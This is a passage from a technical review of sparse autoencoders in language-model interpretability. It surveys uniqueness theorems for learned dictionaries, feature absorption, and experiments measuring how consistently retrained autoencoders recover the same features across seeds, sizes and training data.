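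| Garfinkle and Hillar, chosen codes: m(k − 1)(m choose k) + m | 460 | about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of this larger size on 512 million activations. That is too few for these theorems to guarantee that the data determine a dictionary, but it may still be enough, because the bounds are sufficient but not necessary.

The bound by Garfinkle and Hillar needs far fewer active sets. We can arrange the features in a circle and use only the m runs of k consecutive features. Each run still needs a huge number of samples, because a rival dictionary might use all its possible active sets to represent them. More generally, their theorem requires that, for each feature, the active sets containing it have no other feature in common. It also allows for noise. If every reconstruction is within a small ε of the data, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to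 ε.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend the guarantee by showing that, with more samples and under their conditions, the dictionary that fits the data with the fewest non-zero weights in total is the true one.

They also allow the learned dictionary to have more directions than there are true features, but the guarantee weakens quickly. In the circular arrangement, each surplus direction removes up to k − 1 features from the guarantee. With 4,096 true features and k = 40, 106 surplus directions are enough to leave no feature guaranteed.

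### A known dictionary with undetermined codes

Data can determine the dictionary without determining every code. In an example from Garfinkle and Hillar, the dictionary consists of the five coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The dictionary is identifiable if the data contain enough combinations of each pair of neighbours in the circle e₁, e₂, …, e₅, v. But the activation v − e₅ equals e₁ + e₃, so it has two equally sparse codes.

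Nelson and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.2 that a dictionary can leave the codes undetermined whatever encoder is used. Their dictionary contains two pairs of directions that span the same plane, as the pair e₁ and e₂ does with the pair e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. For any continuous encoder that uses this plane, another encoder has the same reconstruction error but activates different features on some inputs. They prove only that such dictionaries exist, and the one in the proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a single k-dimensional space.

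Their Theorem 3.6 gives conditions under which two SAEs of the same size must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes:

- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small error ε. A small average error is not enough.
- RIP holds for the combined active sets of any two inputs. Nelson and colleagues call this the approximate restricted isometry property, because it ignores combinations that never occur.
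- For each feature, there are two inputs whose active sets share that feature and no other. For any two features, there are also two inputs that each activate one of them and have no active features in common.
- For each active set that occurs, the weights vary enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space.

The theorem also assumes that the activations are bounded and that the weights are optimal for each active set. The two SAEs then agree up to order and sign, with a difference that shrinks to zero as ε does. The argument resembles Hillar and Sommer's, except that the spans of matching active sets are only approximately equal.

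When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original version of the fourth condition was too weak. It required varied weights among all the inputs with a given active set in the first SAE. But the second SAE might divide those inputs among many active sets of its own, and the proof needs varied weights within one of these smaller groups, which the corrected condition ensures.

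The theorem concerns run-to-run identifiability, but its proof does not depend on how an encoder computes its codes. The true dictionary could therefore replace one of the two SAEs, provided it had the same size and met the same conditions. If the other SAE also met them, it would be close to the true dictionary. This assumes that the model's activations are sparse sums of 4,096 directions, or however many the SAE has.

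No real SAE comes close to the accuracy the theorem requires. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the formula in the proof requires ε to be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ times the length of the longest activation. The bound is this small because the proof allows for a rival dictionary that scatters the inputs over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible active sets. So we can use the theorem to identify which properties make agreement possible in the limit, but not to predict how closely two trained SAEs will agree.

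### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so an SAE's size and sparsity are guesses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what happens when the guesses are wrong. They assume that every activation is exactly a non-negative weighted sum of at most K of M fixed directions, called atoms. They also assume the lower bound in RIP, which requires that, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Dv‖ is at least γ‖v‖ whenever v has at most 2K non-zero weights.

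Their Theorem 1 requires the data to be rich, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs with widely varied weights. Consider a rival dictionary that also reconstructs every activation exactly and satisfies the same half of RIP at its own sparsity. It must be the true one, apart from order, if any of the following holds:

- It has the same number of directions and allows the same number of active ones.
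- It allows fewer active directions, whatever its size.
- It has fewer directions and allows fewer than 2K active ones.

A smaller dictionary can therefore be exact only if it sometimes activates at least twice as many directions. The four directions in the plane show that this bound can be met. Suppose each activation is a positive multiple of one of them, so that K = 1. Then e₂ and e₁ − e₂ are enough, because e₁ = (e₁ − e₂) + e₂ and e₁ + e₂ = (e₁ − e₂) + 2e₂, but activations along e₁ or e₁ + e₂ now need two active directions.

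Another theorem gives a bound that holds for almost every dictionary and is often much higher. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary that has a tenth fewer directions, but still more directions than dimensions, needs at least 309 active directions for some activations.

In practice, small SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. Theorem 2 covers dictionaries with fewer than M directions whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible for their size. It assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that the SAE uses the same K, and that the weights have a density bounded above and below. Also, whenever one atom is active, any other must be inactive with at least some fixed probability ρ. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. The dictionary then approximately recovers every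 atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Suppose, for example, that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i². T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of atoms guaranteed grows with √m. We would need four times as many directions to double it.

Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It predicts that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share the features that are common in all of them. But C can be enormous. With K = 32, one step of the proof requires a squared error below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the principle may hold far more widely than the proof shows.

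Another way to handle an unknown number of features is to treat some dictionaries of different sizes as equivalent. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, call a dictionary ε-identifiable if every rival in a specified class either matches it or splits its features into parts. Each true direction must be approximately a positive combination of its own group of rival directions, and no rival direction may belong to two groups. A rival could have "small dog" and "large dog" instead of "dog", but it could not have a direction that contributes to both "dog" and "piano".

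Their Theorem 5.3 proves this kind of identifiability if each activation contains only a few features, the features have substantial weights when active, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Any two features must also occur together so rarely that, among the inputs that contain one, the share that also contain the other is much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 4,096 features, this threshold is about 1.6 per cent.

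### When the sparsest dictionary is wrong

Many concepts in language violate that last condition completely. For example, every text about a dog is also about an animal. Suppose a model represents "animal" with direction a and "dog" with direction d, and all weights are 1. The activation is then a for other animals and a + d for dogs. Another dictionary can replace d with the direction a + d, meaning "animal plus dog".

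| Input | Activation | Code for "animal" and "dog" | Code for "animal" and "animal plus dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A dog | a + d | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. If 40 per cent of the animals are dogs, the true code has 1.4 non-zero weights on average and the rival has 1. The L1 penalty is also lower for the rival. If a and d are perpendicular unit vectors and we rescale a + d to unit length, the weights for a dog add up to 2 in the true code and 1.41 in the rival. Under the TopK objective, the two dictionaries have the same loss if two features can be active, but the rival has a lower loss if only one can.

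The uniqueness theorems do not apply here because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The premise appears in a different form in each of them.

| Theorem | Premise that the example violates |
|---|---|
| Garfinkle and Hillar | The active sets containing "dog" have no other feature in common |
| Nelson and colleagues, Theorem 3.6 | Two inputs share "dog" and no other feature |
| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 2 | "Animal" is sometimes inactive when "dog" is active |
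| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 5.3 | "Animal" is active on only a small share of the inputs with "dog" |

The example also violates the requirement for varied weights. Suppose we restore the variation, so that a dog produces the activation sa + td with different values of s and t. The rival code is then

sa + td = (s − t)a + t(a + d)

This has two non-zero weights unless s = t, so the rival is no longer sparser. But the true dictionary is still not unique. As Peng and colleagues point out, for any positive λ we can replace d with d − λa and add λt to the weight of a. The new code is just as sparse and has no negative weights. The two features are active on the same inputs as before, so the data determine when they are active but not their directions.

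In the rival dictionary for fixed weights, the first feature looks like an "animal" feature, but it turns off whenever the animal is a dog. This is called feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the first feature might label it "animal" without noticing that it excludes dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied features for the first letter of a word because the correct letter is easy to check. For each letter, they trained simple classifiers on a small number of SAE features. If adding a second feature sharply improved the classifier, they counted the letter as split between the two. They then looked for words on which the letter's features stayed off and a more specific feature carried the first-letter information. In Gemma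 Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This fits the dog example, because a wider dictionary has room for more specific directions and a stricter sparsity limit makes the general one less likely to be active alongside them.

Absorption can result from the objective alone. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised SAE with non-negative weights, an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best code. In an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. Let θ be the angle between the directions of "dog" and "animal". When the weights of "dog" are rescaled to have mean 0 and minimum −1, Dorrell proves that −cos θ must lie within the range that "dog" covers while "animal" is off. Since "dog" is always off when "animal" is, this range is the single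 point −1, so cos θ must be 1 and both features would need the same direction.

Varied weights don't prevent this. The weights for a dog with s = 2 and t = 1 add up to 3 in the true code but only 2.41 in the rival. So the dictionary splits or absorbs the hierarchy even if the language model has separate directions for "animal" and "dog". In feature splitting, a broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Dorrell concludes that this is not evidence against hierarchies in the model.

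Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in their Theorem 3. They consider families of three atoms, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat", in which the parent is always active when a child is, and exactly one child is active at a time. If the weights of parents and children vary enough, a large dictionary recovers which of the three are active. This holds for every family that is common enough compared with the families that don't fit in the dictionary.

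The difference comes mainly from the objective. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active features at its true value and minimise only the reconstruction error, so using fewer features than the cap allows does not in itself improve the objective, whereas an L1 penalty rewards every reduction in the total weight.

This account also explains why a general feature might disappear and come back as an SAE grows. If the dictionary has room for only one direction per family, the best choice is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With room for two, it is better to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active on all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but only if the cap on active features is high enough. Otherwise, the combined directions remain useful however large the dictionary is.

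### Features that are active one at a time

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest that SAEs can recover true features only in an extreme case. The paper assumes that the true features are independent, that each is active with the same small probability, and that a matrix W compresses them into an activation with fewer dimensions. Its SAE uses one matrix for the encoder and the transpose of that matrix for the decoder, and has no sparsity penalty. If the directions in W form opposite pairs or regular polygons, Wᵀ is an optimal encoder, but the code it produces generally does not match the true features.

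In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the weights 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They call this feature shrinking. In a second example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and the weights 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the features vanish.

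As the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, almost every nonzero activation contains only one feature. Wᵀ then recovers that feature exactly, giving it the correct weight and giving every other feature a zero or negative weight, which the encoder sets to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal, and that it is unique up to the order of the features if the SAE has exactly as many features as the data.

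Sparse data can have a unique dictionary without being as sparse as Cui and colleagues require. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows k to be as large as half the number of dimensions. Cui and colleagues' requirement is stricter partly because of the geometry of their directions. In the first example, two directions are exact opposites, so the spark is only 2 and no method could tell coefficients of 1.0 and 0.8 from 0.2 and 0. Their uniqueness theorem also requires that no two directions form an acute angle. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem can't cover a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions.

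The rest comes from the encoder. In the second example, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reconstruct the activation exactly. This code isn't the true one either, because three active features are too many to identify in two dimensions. But it fits better than the code the SAE returns, and an encoder consisting of one matrix multiplication and a threshold doesn't find it.

### When training misses the best dictionary

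Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any learning method that reconstructs the data exactly with sparse codes. It doesn't guarantee that such a method exists or that gradient descent is one. Even when only one dictionary has the lowest possible error, training can stop at one with higher error.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They generated 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and 100,000 activations, each a sum of five directions with positive weights. Random directions like these satisfy the spark condition almost surely, and the true dictionary and codes reconstruct the data with zero error. A standard SAE still had a mean squared error of 0.026. The average cosine between its directions and the true ones was 0.48 under the best matching.

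Another version of the SAE, which learns its features in a fixed order beginning with the most common, had an error of 0.007 and an average cosine of 0.81. The standard SAE had therefore not found the best available dictionary. The sample is far smaller than the roughly 450 million that Hillar and Sommer's bound for random codes requires, so their theorem does not guarantee uniqueness here. But a shortage of data can't explain why the standard SAE fitted the same 100 directions so much worse.

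Chen and colleagues prove that one training method recovers the true features. The method controls how often each feature is active by adjusting its activation threshold. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed thresholds, and data generated from random Gaussian directions in which features rarely occur together. Co-occurrence must stay below about 1/√n, where n is the number of features, which is the same limit they need for identifiability. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached this limit of 6.25 per cent. Related features such as "animal" and "dog" occur together far more often than that.

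Nelson and colleagues suspect that their improved SAEs still differ between runs on real activations mainly because of optimisation, but say the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations adequately.

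## Whether retrained sparse autoencoders find the same features

We can't use the uniqueness theorems to predict how closely two trained SAEs will agree, so researchers train several and compare them. The share of features they find in common ranges from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The results vary partly because the SAEs differ and partly because studies use different criteria for deciding that two features are the same.

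### Comparing two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 17 in one run has no particular relation to feature 17 in another. To compare two runs, we first have to pair up their features. Most studies measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. One method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features have the same neighbour. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

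Suppose one run learns two nearly identical directions for "east" and one for "north", while a second run learns one each for "east", "north" and "up". Nearest-neighbour matching finds a match for every feature of the first run. One-to-one matching must pair one of the duplicates with "up", so only two of the three features match. The choice of method makes little difference with real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm gives most features their nearest neighbour anyway. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98 per cent overlap between the sets of features that the two methods match.

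The threshold for counting two features as the same matters more. Most studies require a cosine of at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the nearest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But it is also generous, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so each has about as large a component perpendicular to the other as along it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 but only 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2.

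Each feature also has two vectors, an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that adds it to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder columns. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder to pair a feature with the same counterpart, with both cosines at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose and a strict count of matching features, along with an average cosine. The average alone is hard to interpret, since 0.8 could mean that all the features are fairly similar to their counterparts, or that most are identical and the rest unrelated.

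Cosines can also be misleading if the activations lie far from the origin, because any two directions that include the common offset then look alike. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations of the small language model Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

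None of these measures uses the codes. To compare codes on an input, we can pair the features across runs, then divide the number active in both runs by the number active in either. If each code has 40 active features and 23 of them match, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40.

Finally, the runs have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. A match between two of these SAEs is weaker evidence than it looks, because their features may have been similar before training began.

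### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and varied only the initial weights. By the strict criterion, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share kept falling as they added runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero.

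Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, as measured by how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it is active. One unmatched feature responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91. Its counterpart in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was 0.27. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

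Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match. On average, about 75 per cent did, so two runs typically share about three quarters of their features by this measure. We can't compare this directly with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because the criterion is looser, the dictionary is half the size and the activations come from a different part of a different model.

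Features also differ widely around the average. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent and count as unstable. The remaining 38 per cent fell in between.

These proportions depend on the type of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary at several sparsity levels at once.

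| SAE on GPT-2 | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the fewest unstable features, but it needs about three times as many active features as TopK for a similar fit. The stability fits the earlier example of the activation (2, 1), where only the L1 penalty favoured one code over the other. It doesn't show that L1 features are closer to the truth, because the same penalty also favours a dictionary that absorbs "animal" into "dog", and every run may absorb it in the same way.

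Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs do. But Brzozowski and Chung point out that Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in their settings. One possible reason is that the studies had different numbers of dead features, which never activate.

### What the unstable features do

The unstable features matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of either stable or unstable features from the codes. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent). Deleting unstable features barely changed the explained variance and did little harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Deleting stable features did much more damage. Rarity can't explain this difference, because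 four unstable features are together active more often than one stable feature.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features but only 11 per cent of those for stable features. For "phrase", the figures are 4 and 32 per cent. Given only the description, GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88 per cent accuracy. So an analyst who works mainly with broad, frequent features is less likely to lose them when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed than one who studies a rare spelling pattern.

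The unstable features differ from run to run, but they tend to lie in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one run's unstable features vary, and these directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. By their measure, however, the unstable features spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. In GPT-2, the unstable features would therefore occupy 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so the shared region only loosely constrains where an unstable feature will point.

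Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the SAE method alone could produce the agreement by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across seeds, although many still received descriptions that scored well. The stable features of the trained GPT-2 must therefore reflect something it learned, but we can't yet say whether they are the units it computes with.

### Similar dictionaries, different codes

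Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. After features from two runs were paired one-to-one, the average cosine similarity between the dictionaries was 0.81, but the Jaccard overlap between the codes was only 0.40. This means that on a typical input, about 17 of the 40 active features in one run had no active counterpart in the other.

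Three changes to the sparse autoencoder were tested, each added to the ones before. AbsTopK keeps the 40 weights with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. The isometry penalty encourages directions to be perpendicular if they are likely to be active together. The multistep encoder revises its code five times instead of computing it in a single step.

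| SAE | Reconstruction error, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Code overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| The same with multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On Pythia, the simplest change, AbsTopK, raised the code overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, and both later additions lowered it. On DINOv2, an image model, the isometry penalty raised the overlap, but the multistep encoder again brought it below that of plain TopK.

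To test whether the encoders were the problem, Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that adds one direction at a time. For TopK on Pythia, the overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.35. For AbsTopK it fell from 0.63 to 0.40, and the isometry penalty then raised it to 0.47. So the penalty makes the codes less ambiguous for this method, as the theory suggests, but doesn't help the SAE's own encoder. The drop for AbsTopK also means that its high overlap came partly from its encoder. Two similar encoders can produce the same code out of several equally good ones, even if that code isn't the correct one.

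### Larger dictionaries

If SAEs discovered a fixed list of features, a larger SAE should keep the features of a smaller one and add new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with a method they call stitching. They added a feature from a larger SAE, along with its weight on each input, to a smaller SAE and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant that the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. In those cases, they replaced the similar features in the smaller SAE with the new one.

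Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE also did considerably worse on text where this feature was active, so small SAEs miss some features.

Some of the features that did have counterparts resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, rather than being narrower versions of one broad feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, using two at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no feature for "blue".

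To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a model's activations. It represented each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only the descriptions of the basic directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The basic directions also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

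The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" direction may contain something specific to Einstein as well as what he shares with other scientists and other Germans. If GPT-2 itself represents Einstein this way, the feature is not an artefact of the SAE, even though it can be decomposed.

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by measuring how many features persist as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search and similar tasks. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73 per cent for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. When they matched features by whether their weights rose and fell together across texts, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. More common features were more likely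 to persist.

These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, because a large SAE can keep most of a small SAE's features and still have many that the small one lacks. But 70 per cent of 4,096 is only about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The comparison does not show stability for most of the features that people study in large SAEs.

As their theory predicts, Peng and colleagues also found that a general feature faded and then returned as the dictionary grew. The best feature for words beginning with "a" at first matched those words less well, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest one. Some of the splitting seen in larger SAEs may therefore come from too tight a limit on active features.

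### Less data and different data

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The shorter runs often came close to the reference in reconstruction and on several other tests, but their features were not close to the reference's. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. A "counterpart" is a feature whose encoder and decoder are matched to the same feature in the reference, however dissimilar the two features are.

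| SAE | Training tokens | Has a counterpart | Both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| L1 penalty | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| L1 penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

A feature and its counterpart can respond to different things. In one pair with a similarity below 0.2, one feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. The high figures in that column may also come from starting the runs with the same weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish have the same position in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably did share initial weights. If so, runs with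 different seeds would agree even less.

Training on more data makes features more stable, but with diminishing returns. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even though the longest runs used 10 billion tokens.

SAEs also share fewer features when they are trained on different kinds of text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections, including one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between any two collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15 per cent of those directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent, so SAE features depend much less on the choice of text than principal components do. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs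 on Pythia-70M with two broad collections of text, the Pile and Dolma. The average similarity between dictionaries was 0.1 to 0.2 lower when they came from different collections than when they came from the same one.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Two runs sometimes find different features because no single set of features is the correct one. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 that together reconstruct this cycle. An SAE has to cover the plane of the circle with separate directions, and it can place them in many ways.

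Suppose an SAE with non-negative weights has three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It can reconstruct any point exactly with two of them. The unit vector at 30 degrees, for example, is 1.15 times the first direction plus 0.58 times the second. A second SAE, with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, can do the same. It reconstructs that vector as 1.15 times the direction at 60 degrees plus 0.58 times the one at 300. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries have the same loss under either TopK or an L1 penalty.

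The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the SAEs have no features in common. Their features would also get different labels. With Monday at 0 degrees and the other days in order, the first SAE has features that peak on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday. The second has features that peak on Tuesday and Sunday, and one that is equally strong on Thursday and Friday. But both sets of features lie in the same plane, and using all three features together would give the same result with either SAE.

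A larger dictionary can remove this ambiguity. With seven directions, one for each day, a single active feature is enough, and no other arrangement of seven is as sparse. But this doesn't work for a quantity that varies continuously, such as hue or the time of day, because no finite dictionary has a direction for every value.

Gerasimov and colleagues summarise Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) as arguing that we should expect SAEs to differ between seeds when concepts have several dimensions, because several bases are valid. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest that if a model has nonlinear features, different SAEs may find different linear approximations to them.

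To test whether shared dimensions could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were unrestricted and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly with every seed, but features matched to the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

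Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the mismatches. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced directions, which satisfies the 0.7 threshold. If each run had scattered 20 directions around the plane, nearly every feature would have had a match. It must be that either many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane or few of them covered it. In real models, rotation alone could cause more mismatches if concepts have more dimensions. In ten dimensions, it takes more than a hundred directions to guarantee a match at this threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

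### Poor training or a real choice

Paulo and Belrose think retrained SAEs find different features because the SAE's error function has many local minima. If they are right, better training could solve the problem.

Experiments with known features show that poor training can make SAEs disagree substantially. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions, 40 of them active at a time, and added no noise, so the true dictionary fits perfectly. Two TopK SAEs trained on these data had an average dictionary similarity of only 0.61 and a code overlap of 0.11. Part of the problem was that the true weights could be negative, which TopK does not allow. Switching to AbsTopK raised the figures to 0.94 and 0.49, and adding the isometry penalty and the multistep encoder raised them to 0.999 and 0.997. Disagreement between ordinary SAEs therefore does not prove that a model lacks a true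 list of features.

On real activations, however, the multistep encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. This fits the suspicion that optimisation causes the disagreement. We would also expect this if many dictionaries fitted the activations about equally well, because a more flexible encoder could then reduce the error without making the runs agree more. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether runs that disagree have reached the lowest possible error, and nobody knows what that error is for a language model.

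The evidence is better for the frequent features. They reappear with new seeds and in larger dictionaries, many of them also reappear when the text changes, and few features are stable when the model's weights are random. This would be hard to explain if all decompositions were equally good. For the rest, the share of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens suggests that longer training with the same method won't be enough. A better method might make them stable. For concepts with several dimensions, the whole subspace may be a more sensible unit than a single feature.

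### Attempts to make runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) tries to make runs agree by requiring each direction to stay close to a weighted average of representative data points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Brzozowski and Chung found that every run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the distance between runs was zero before training. This shared starting point was the main reason for the method's apparent success, and agreement produced this way is little evidence about the data.

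They repeated the comparison with the two ingredients separated. The table shows the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity after one-to-one pairing, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
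| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

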